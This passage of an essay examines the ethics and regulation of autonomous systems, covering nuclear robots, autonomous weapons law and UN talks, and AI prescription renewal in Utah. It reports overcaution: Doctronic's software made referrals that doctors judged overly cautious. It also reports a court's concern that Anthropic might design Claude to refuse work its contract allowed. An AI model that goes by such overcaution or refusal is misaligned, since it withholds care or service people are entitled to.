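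One of these principles is stricter than ALARP, which tolerates some remaining risk. Under it, workers should come near the robot only after the developer has shown that it cannot harm them "under any circumstance, including failures". A developer could satisfy this rule by keeping people behind a wall, but could hardly do so by testing a robot that works beside them. The wall also has a drawback if it slows the clean-up of a leaking store.

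The principle that a robot must benefit its operators or users can also be hard to apply. A robot that takes over glovebox work spares workers a radiation dose but may also eliminate their jobs. Consultation would reveal this conflict, but the white paper gives no rule for resolving it.

### What nuclear regulators ask of AI

ONR set out its general position in an April 2024 policy paper. ONR's rules are neutral about technology, so it holds AI to the same principles as anything else on a nuclear site. The operator chooses the technology and must show that it is safe.

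Later that year the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that approval by one of them does not bind the others. The paper sorts AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how much autonomy they have. A program that suggests changes to the maintenance of safety equipment could do serious damage, but people have time to check its suggestions. People may not have time to check the actions of a program that directly controls a reactor, so the program has to work properly or more robust equipment has to make up for its failure.

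The regulators know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They therefore suggest relying on the rest of the design for safety, such as a conventional device that limits what the AI can make the plant do. They also prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, which will sometimes mean not using AI. They think human supervision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people who watch a machine work well for months may stop checking it.

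The regulators' example of a good use is a glovebox. An AI system might damage the containment, but they think this risk could be negligible compared with the dose that workers would avoid. The case is persuasive largely because a small breach would mainly endanger workers in the room, who are also the ones spared the dose. The sludge store is a harder case because its neighbours would bear the risk for the workers' benefit.

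The paper gives little guidance on how a system should behave. The regulators say developers should be able to verify that safety is the top priority in the system's decisions, but they don't say whose safety comes first when workers and the public are both at risk. They mention ethical standards, including privacy and non-discrimination, without turning them into rules for a machine. An operator would still have to decide whether a robot that loses track of a container should hold on, put it down or call for help, and justify that choice in its safety case.

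More recent work has mostly been about how to check AI. In 2025 and 2026, ONR worked with other regulators and several nuclear companies to examine two proposed uses of software that interprets images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing rules, but it is not a formal regulatory position. ONR found few examples of AI in operational use on nuclear sites, especially for safety-related work. It wants a gradual move towards more autonomous and more safety-significant uses, and suggests that operators may need extra protective measures until they understand how the system behaves.

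Adelard, a consultancy commissioned by ONR, was more cautious. In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), it judged AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessment, and recommended developing methods for systems with limited control before attempting full autonomy. International work is also at an early stage. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, in a series that presents good practice and practical examples. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts from several countries studied AI that monitors a power station in real time.

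### Whether agreement is easier on a nuclear site

People should arguably find it easier to agree about robots in nuclear facilities than about those on the roads. The site is closed, so a child cannot wander up to the machine. The workers are trained, and the operator knows who they are and can ask them what they want. A regulator with long experience of balancing risks can also settle disputes that would drag on elsewhere. This argument seems right for a robot that inspects a sealed room and harms nobody if it stops.

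Even with a single nuclear regulator, views can differ. ONR's 2026 project also involved the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the defence nuclear regulator, and an operator may have to satisfy environmental and security law along with ALARP. The UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that people differ over what is "reasonable", and that excessive caution about one risk has sometimes increased another. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, a government-commissioned review found "a culture of risk aversion" among both regulators and operators. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026. The disagreement is partly about paperwork and partly about the ethical question of how much present cost and delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

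Restricting access to a nuclear site does not protect later generations from its waste. Radioactive waste can outlast the company that made it, and nobody can consult the people who will inherit it. ONR expects operators to protect future generations as effectively as the present one, and usually rejects the argument that decommissioning can be postponed because future costs count for less. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a bill due in a century counts for less than a hundredth of the same bill today, so without that rule an operator could nearly always make delay look cheap.

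An operator might reasonably propose to wait ten years for a robot that would spare its workers most of their radiation dose. During that time, however, the building would age and the people who remember what is in it would retire. Two people who both care about workers and future generations could disagree on whether to wait, and knowing more about the robot would settle only part of the disagreement.

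Job losses raise a separate difficulty because ALARP has no obvious way to account for them. Losing a job doesn't normally count as a harm to health and safety or a cost to the operator, and it may even save the operator money. A worker whose radiation dose is well below the legal limit might prefer to accept the dose and keep her job, and it would be odd to tell her that the robot is for her benefit. The opposite view is that nobody should have to accept radiation to earn a living if a machine can do the work. Adelard adds that relying on AI could slowly erode safety skills across the industry, leaving fewer people able to step in when a machine fails.

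Agreement on the right behaviour is likely to be hardest to reach for emergencies. A reactor's protection system already acts without human approval when certain measurements pass set limits. Engineers fixed those limits beforehand, and operators can learn exactly what the system will do. An autonomous system might have to choose what to do in a situation that nobody described in advance. For example, a container might break and leak in a room with one worker inside. Closing the door at once would protect everyone else in the building but trap him with the leak, while waiting 20 seconds would probably let him out. A remote operator could not help if the decision took longer than that or the link had failed.

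Ordinary dose limits offer little guidance here either, because they apply to planned work, and emergency workers may knowingly accept higher doses. The man in the room has not agreed to a higher dose, and he has no choice if the machine shuts the door. Some people would accept this to protect a larger number, while others would think it wrong to trap him when he still had a good chance of getting out. The operator has to choose a rule for the door before any accident, but unlike a car manufacturer, it can at least consult the people who will work in the room.

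## Autonomous weapons and other military systems

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. After someone activates it, its sensors compare what they detect with a stored description of a target, such as the heat or radar signature of a type of tank. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws that protect people in war, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

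The ICRC counts simple devices such as landmines, which detect a footstep or a vehicle and explode, as autonomous weapons, along with systems that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. It excludes drones that only steer themselves to a target a person has chosen, and software that only recommends targets. Apart from mines, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can cancel the attack. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, armed drones that could strike on their own had already appeared in a few conflict zones. Both reports could be true, because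 the drones may have directly targeted vehicles rather than people.

Because a weapon is meant to do harm, its designer needs a rule that separates the people and things it may attack from those it may not. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, provides this rule and binds commanders and soldiers whatever weapon they use. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore have more agreed requirements to work from than designers of care robots do, although states wrote those requirements for people to interpret.

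### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and protects soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or unconscious. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Tanks and warships nearly always meet this test, and lawyers call them military objectives by nature. A civilian bus meets it only while it is carrying troops. A machine that can recognise a bus perfectly would still have to work out what the bus is being used for.

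People are harder to classify than objects because a machine may have to judge what they intend. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target while he does it to help the enemy, but not if he does it for personal gain. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A white flag is also ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

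Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The harm includes indirect effects that the attacker could reasonably foresee. If a strike on a substation cuts off a hospital's electricity, patients who die days later count, as does anyone harmed near the substation. Military advantage has no unit of measurement and depends on what else the army is doing.

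An armed drone searching for enemy radars might find one beside a farmhouse with three people inside. If the radar is about to guide missiles towards a large group of aircraft, a commander might reasonably decide that destroying it justifies the danger to the family. By the next morning, the aircraft have landed and the front has moved. The radar looks the same and the family is still there, but destroying it would now achieve very little. A fixed limit on civilian deaths would either allow both strikes or forbid both, because the same three people are at risk each time. A programmer could give the radar a value that changes with the military situation, but somebody would have to keep updating it and decide how many civilian deaths each value could justify, which the law does not specify.

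Armed forces have sometimes used casualty estimates to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval. The officer must still judge whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm. States also disagree about how much of an operation to consider when assessing that advantage. The ICRC accepts that the advantage of hitting one radar may depend on a plan to disable a whole air-defence network, provided the attack has defined limits. A weapon that patrols for any target that appears is not part of such a plan.

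The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a method that spares civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give civilians effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. A machine would have to detect that the situation had changed, for example because an ambulance had stopped next to its target, and recognise that the change mattered. A self-deactivation feature does not satisfy the rule on its own. In the ICRC's view, a commander also cannot excuse a missed precaution by saying the weapon was too fast to stop, because the law may have required a slower weapon.

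The ICRC holds that people, not machines, must make these legal judgements. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied that every strike it might make will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for a weapon that spends two hours looking for one type of submarine in an empty stretch of sea, but would be close to impossible for one that spends a week looking for trucks in a city. Engineers can make this easier by limiting the places, tasks and circumstances in which the weapon may act.

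### Prohibition, human control and existing law

The ICRC's advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. It would allow others within limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would similarly prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

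The main argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person can go from lawful target to protected casualty within seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. A swarm that could not recognise surrender might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. Landmines are a discouraging precedent for restrictions short of a ban. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, but most then decided that restrictions were not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC would rather states followed the precedent of blinding lasers, which they banned before any army had used them in battle.

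ICRC's proposed distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is hard to apply to a tank, because its crew may be surrendering when the missile arrives. The proposal would still permit a weapon that reacts to the tank, because a tank is unlikely to become a civilian object between activation and strike. That is a good reason to trust the weapon's classification of the tank, but it does little to protect the crew. Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would also stop an army from using them on a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, even though the army may lawfully attack the bridge by other means.

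Other states emphasise human judgement or control over whatever weapons exist. Seventy of them said in a joint statement in 2022 that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement if the use of weapons is to comply with the law. This approach can allow missile defences that have to react faster than a person could, and it keeps a commander answerable for the result. Its weakness is that governments can interpret "appropriate" differently. One may take it to mean that a person approves each target, and another that an officer approves a search area and a time limit.

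The third position is that existing law is enough. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Israel argued in 2018 that weapons never "decide" anything, because humans always decide to use them. Existing law applies whatever technology a weapon uses. It already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and it obliges many states to review new weapons before adopting them. Supporters can also argue that a ban might rule out a future weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the artillery it replaced.

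The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that existing law applies to autonomous weapons but notes that states disagree about what limits it sets. Each state also reviews its own weapons, so one may approve a design that another would reject. With a treaty, developers would at least know which designs to avoid before spending money on them.

### Whether machines would obey the rules better

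Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could fight more lawfully than people. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Frightened or angry soldiers sometimes kill people they should have spared. A soldier who fears for his life has a reason to shoot first, while a robot has no life to protect and could wait until it was sure. Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", a program to block strikes that broke its coded rules.

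A weapon without fear could wait longer before firing, but it would be no better at telling a surrender from an attack. It would also lack the pity or disgust that leads some soldiers to refuse a criminal order. If a commander could override its rules and told it to kill prisoners, it would kill them. Arkin's claim therefore applies to a machine that can make the distinctions the law requires and whose rules its owners cannot easily override. If such a machine harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, the case for using it would be strong.

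The ICRC responds that promoters often describe new weapons as more humane, yet the most technologically advanced recent wars have caused widespread devastation. This is a fair reason to be wary of promoters' claims, but it is weak evidence about autonomy, because people selected most of the targets in those wars and the results depended on what commanders were willing to attack as well as on the weapons.

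Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explain the argument from human dignity, that a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim however accurate the machine is. But an artillery crew may shell people it has never seen, and it is not obvious that those victims die with more dignity. A defender could reply that the crew at least considered that particular attack and could have refused. Even so, people living near the front might prefer whichever weapon was less likely to kill them by mistake.

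A commander who releases a weapon over a city for a week has little control over any particular strike and little idea of what it will hit, so he may fall into the responsibility gap that Burton and colleagues describe. The law can still hold him accountable, but this is hard to call fair unless he could have foreseen what would happen. Tight limits on time and area also help here, because they let him foresee the possible strikes.

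The last objection is that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. Menon and Alexander discuss one restraint on war, the public's reluctance to lose soldiers. Taddeo and Blanchard add that leaders would no longer have to overcome objections from military personnel, and that a weaker side facing machines might turn to terrorism. Remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles already raise much of this concern, so it is not unique to autonomy. Engineers can't solve the problem through better design, and a more accurate weapon might make it worse by making the use of force seem to have few bad consequences.

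### What engineers can take from the areas of agreement

Taddeo and Blanchard describe the debate as deeply polarised over whether autonomous weapons are ethically acceptable and legally sound. They do find a consensus that anyone deciding the matter should consider human dignity, the law of armed conflict and international stability. This is their reading of the literature, given in the introduction to a paper about definitions, and they did not measure the level of agreement.

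The legal part of this consensus is the most useful to an engineer because it raises questions that a test can answer, such as how often the weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in rain, or whether it shuts down when it leaves its permitted area. Testing cannot settle what error rate is acceptable. There is no comparable test for dignity or for international stability, which depends on what governments do with the weapon after delivery. An engineer can agree that dignity matters and still not know whether to build a weapon that targets people.

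The parties do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Taddeo and Blanchard found 12 official definitions. The British one from 2018 covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and no machine at the time could do that. China's 2018 definition required, among other things, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A government using either definition could renounce autonomous weapons and still develop the kind that the ICRC worries about. The same design could also count as autonomous in one country but not in another.

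### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have held formal talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as having repeatedly used this power to prevent treaty negotiations.

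A group of government experts spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Their December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for legal reviews and for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" throughout a weapon's life. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July 2026 draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. ICRC supported that draft but wanted to add a ban on weapons that target people and to restore an earlier provision limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

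The experts adopted a weaker text on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, and the final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, or those four properties. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. This was a loss for engineers, who can specify and test a weapon's predictability and reliability, whereas judgement depends on the people who use it.

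Governments also interpret the remaining wording differently. A United Nations transcript records Turkey's understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control. A state that wanted stricter rules could accept the same wording but interpret it as requiring much more.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The members gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters,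 says the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries favour binding rules within a fairly short time. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee in October. Under the consensus rule, however, supporters cannot outvote the military powers that build many of the weapons.

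### National rules

With no treaty in force, developers work mainly to national policies. The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match its operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. The directive doesn't ban any category of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve every strike.

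Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024, applies to military AI from weapons to office software. It puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers are answerable for how their organisations use AI. The policy is broader than the American directive but less specific about how a weapon should behave.

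Australia's Method for Ethical AI in Defence (2021) is a report by government scientists and their colleagues. It is not binding policy and has no authority to stop a weapon. It groups the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and provides a checklist, a risk matrix and a fuller assurance plan for large projects. An Australian team therefore gets more help with procedure than an American one.

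A weapon could meet the American requirements and still fall within the ICRC's proposed ban, for example if it targeted people in a small area for ten minutes under an officer's supervision. All three documents leave the hardest judgements to the people who run or approve the project. They make it easier to find out afterwards who made a judgement and on what evidence.

### A developer's limits against a ministry's

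In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, disagreed over whether a supplier may restrict how armed forces use its product. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* traces the dispute to negotiations over a $200 million contract. Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against the use of its models in autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

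According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that AI models are not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. The government replied that the company's restrictions on Claude left it unsure how it could use the model and might disable military systems during an operation. Both arguments concern safety, since a model that selects the wrong target may kill civilians and one that stops working during a battle may get soldiers killed.

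In August a federal judge in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and blocked the designation, calling it "illegal and baseless". In September a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the label depended on what the company does, not on its motives. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed.

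The rulings matter to any developer that builds ethical limits into a military product, since the customer may treat those limits as a defect. Neither court had to decide whether AI models should control weapons. A contract that stated each limit, and what the system would do on reaching it, would reduce the risk of a surprise in combat, but it wouldn't help if the developer and customer disagreed about whether the limit should exist.

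### Supply, mine clearance and casualties

Many military machines have no weapons, and the requirements for them have more in common with those for civilian machines. A driverless supply truck can injure people on the road much as a civilian truck can. But an enemy can easily ambush a truck that always stops for a person in its path. Its designers have to decide how much danger to a bystander is acceptable to protect the cargo, and the answer might reasonably be different for blood going to a field hospital than for spare parts.

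The alternative to a mine-clearing robot is usually a person with a metal detector or a field that nobody can use. The robot keeps the deminer out of danger, but a mine it misses may kill a farmer years later. An army opening a lane under fire may accept some missed mines because waiting would be more dangerous. A charity clearing the same land for a village has far less reason to hurry, so the same robot would need to meet a stricter standard.

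A machine that evacuates casualties raises problems closer to those of medicine. Moving an injured soldier could worsen a spinal injury, but he could bleed to death if left. He may be unconscious and unable to agree to either. The law of armed conflict still applies. Under the Geneva Conventions, only medical urgency may determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A rescue system that always collected its own side's soldiers first would break this rule whenever an enemy needed help more urgently.

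ATRACT, a British research project, has worked on a drone system to help front-line medics find casualties and decide whom to treat first. A team on a project like this could turn the British ministry's five principles into a checklist along these lines:

| Principle | Question about the design | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Does the drone assess an injured enemy or civilian as carefully as a soldier on its own side? | Trials with casualties in different uniforms and in civilian clothes |
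| Responsibility | Who answers for the order of treatment? | A named medic who can reject the drone's ranking, and a record of both decisions |
| Understanding | Can a medic see why the drone ranked one person above another? | Trials with medics working under time pressure |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Does it detect injuries equally well in men and women and on dark and light skin? | Separate error rates for each group |
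| Reliability | What does it do in smoke, or when it loses its radio link? | Field tests with smoke and jamming |

The questions turn broad principles into tasks for particular people, and some answers could stop the project. If the drone missed far more injuries on dark skin than on light skin, for instance, the team would have to fix the fault or tell medics not to rely on the drone. Other problems require a choice between two harms. A hovering drone may help a medic reach someone in time, but it may also show the enemy where the wounded are. The medics and soldiers who would use it can give their views on that risk before anyone is hurt, but a civilian caught in the fighting will probably never have the chance.

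The team also has to consider what else its software could do. A program that finds a wounded person from the air could also help a weapon find one. The team would then face the dispute over weapons that target people, even though its project began with a medical purpose, and the rescue drone's checklist would not settle that dispute.

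## Clinical systems and care robots

Doctors, like soldiers, already work under detailed ethical rules, including duties to obtain consent and protect confidentiality. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress grouped such duties under four principles that medical schools still teach: respect for autonomy (a person's right to make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice.

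These principles do not settle how a machine should behave, because they rely on a professional to interpret them. A doctor who can see that a patient is frightened may explain a risk again or suggest sleeping on the decision, although no rule requires it. Nobody has to specify this judgement while a doctor is supplying it. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They argue that the gap arises partly because machines are taking over work that used to depend on human interpretation and ethical judgement.

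### Consent, confidentiality and quality of life

It is unclear how much a patient needs to know about a machine before she can consent to its use. A simple statement such as "the software misses 3 per cent of tumours" would mislead a woman with dense breast tissue if the software missed 10 per cent of tumours in women with such tissue. A full account of the software's weaknesses might run to fifty pages, and hardly any patients would read it.

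Menon and Alexander note that sharing medical information with other systems or practitioners may reduce risk, but must be weighed against the patient's privacy. For example, a pharmacy's software would catch more dangerous drug combinations if it could read psychiatric records, but a patient in a small town might not want the pharmacist to see hers.

Health economists often weigh benefit against harm using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. A treatment that offers ten years at 0.6 is worth 6 QALYs, and one that offers seven years at 0.9 is worth 6.3, so software that maximised QALYs would recommend the second. The father of a nine-year-old might prefer the first because he would probably live to see her grow up. The measure also gives less value to prolonging the life of someone with a lasting disability,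 since each year of that life counts for less. Menon and Alexander question whether an autonomous system could judge quality of life adequately, and whether the public would accept such a decision from a machine. Software can avoid part of the problem by letting the patient choose between the treatments, but an unconscious patient cannot choose.

### Where to set a screening threshold

Suppose a program examines scans from 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. It gives each scan a score and refers everyone above a threshold for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue for testing. The developer can choose from three thresholds.

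| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | People referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 198 | 278 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 990 | 1,085 |

The program is equally good at reading scans in all three rows. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one finds ten more cancers and causes 297 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra cancer. Moving from medium to low finds another five cancers and causes 495 more false alarms, or 99 for each. Testing can establish these figures, but not whether finding one more cancer is worth 99 unnecessary biopsies.

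QALYs make the choice more explicit. If finding a cancer early gains the patient 5 QALYs on average, the low threshold gains 25 QALYs over the medium one. Divided among the 495 extra false alarms, that is about 18 days of healthy life each. The low threshold is therefore better if the average false alarm does less harm than losing 18 days of healthy life. A week of worry and a sore breast is probably less harmful than that, but some biopsies cause infections, and some people go on fearing cancer for months after a clear result, so two competent teams could agree on every number in the table and still choose different thresholds.

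The calculation also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, which is the same problem as with totals of road deaths. A patient with cancer gains years of life, while hundreds of healthy people each lose a little. Someone who must travel a day for a biopsy or pay for it herself loses more than most.

The best threshold for one program may be bad for a hospital. If the hospital can perform only 600 biopsies a year, the low threshold leaves 485 people waiting, some of whom will have cancer. Menon and Alexander warn that systems that each optimise their own part of a patient's care may send people for unnecessary scans and treatment.

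### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is testing software that will make this kind of choice with progressively less supervision. A 2024 state law allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules for a limited trial, and in January 2026 the office announced a trial with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

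A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs, and decides whether to renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may renew only drugs she has already been prescribed, from a list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

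The software must hand over to a doctor if the records conflict, the case is complex or the patient's answers suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. Under the agreement, doctors check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian report from October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the published results describe a closely supervised system.

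Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information first. The software referred the other 28 per cent of cases to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious. In every 100 requests, then, the software recommended about six renewals that a doctor wanted to look into further, and made about nine referrals that the doctors considered overly cautious.

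Changing the software to reduce one of these numbers would probably increase the other. The state office thinks "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. He has a commercial interest in more approvals, but an unnecessary referral can also harm a patient whose tablets run out while she waits.

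The results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases. When one doctor wanted more information, a second looked at the case. In 97 per cent of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. This measure is generous because the first doctor may have noticed something that the second missed. After about three months, the state office wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

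The agreement lists the rate at which doctors agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum. In a second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, doctors must agree with the software more than 98 per cent of the time in the first phase and more than 99 per cent in the second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91 per cent would fall short, although the two pilots may count agreement differently. Legion's software must also hand over on specific signs, including suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy, which are easier to test for than "clinical complexity".

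After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed changes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs that Doctronic's software could renew. Before each renewal of certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, other medicines and planned operations, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the company to be responsible for renewals much as a doctor would be.

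Utah has since gone further by letting an app issue first prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app, from Nolla Health, has prescribed eight acne creams and gels since October. Doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, then at least a tenth each month. Less review is easier to defend for these treatments than for heart drugs, since the likely side effects are redness and peeling. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that AI tools practising alone would have to meet the very high standards set for humans, and that he doubted they could.

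### A good doctor or no care

Whyte's standard assumes that the patient would otherwise see a human doctor. For someone with no doctor, the alternative may be going without treatment.

One argument for comparing the system with a good doctor is that patients deserve care of that standard. If "better than nothing" is enough, almost any system will pass in a poor or remote area, and governments may feel less pressure to send doctors there. Patients there could be left permanently with a machine that a city hospital would reject. A bad system can also be worse than nothing. For example, a person with chest pain who would have gone to hospital may stay at home because the software reassured him.

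The opposing argument is that insisting on a doctor's standard where there is no doctor protects nobody, and denies people a system that would help them because the system would help someone else less. Menon and Alexander suggest that where no comparable human is available, developers should balance the risks of incorrect diagnosis or surgery against the risks of no treatment.

Both arguments appeared in Utah. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. Its members argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the American consumer group Public Citizen also denied that renewal is low-risk administration. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response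 to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

Critics also wanted Doctronic to use each patient's full medical record. A record of dispensed medicines shows that a patient collected her blood-pressure tablets but not that her kidneys have begun to fail. The state office accepted in its memorandum that using full records would be better in principle, but argued that ordinary care often falls short of this standard too. Busy clinics approve renewals in batches with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states may supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone.

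The comparison gives the state's case limited support. The memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and talk to her face to face, and that an emergency doctor can examine her. It also concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats. The office relied partly on excluding riskier drugs and on review by doctors, but that review is due to shrink in later phases.

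The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, partly because of cost. Faster renewal would not help people who stop taking their medication because of side effects or because they feel well. The office does not know who uses the service. It may greatly help patients without a doctor, but a patient who stops seeing her doctor because the app is quicker may miss a check that would have caught a problem.

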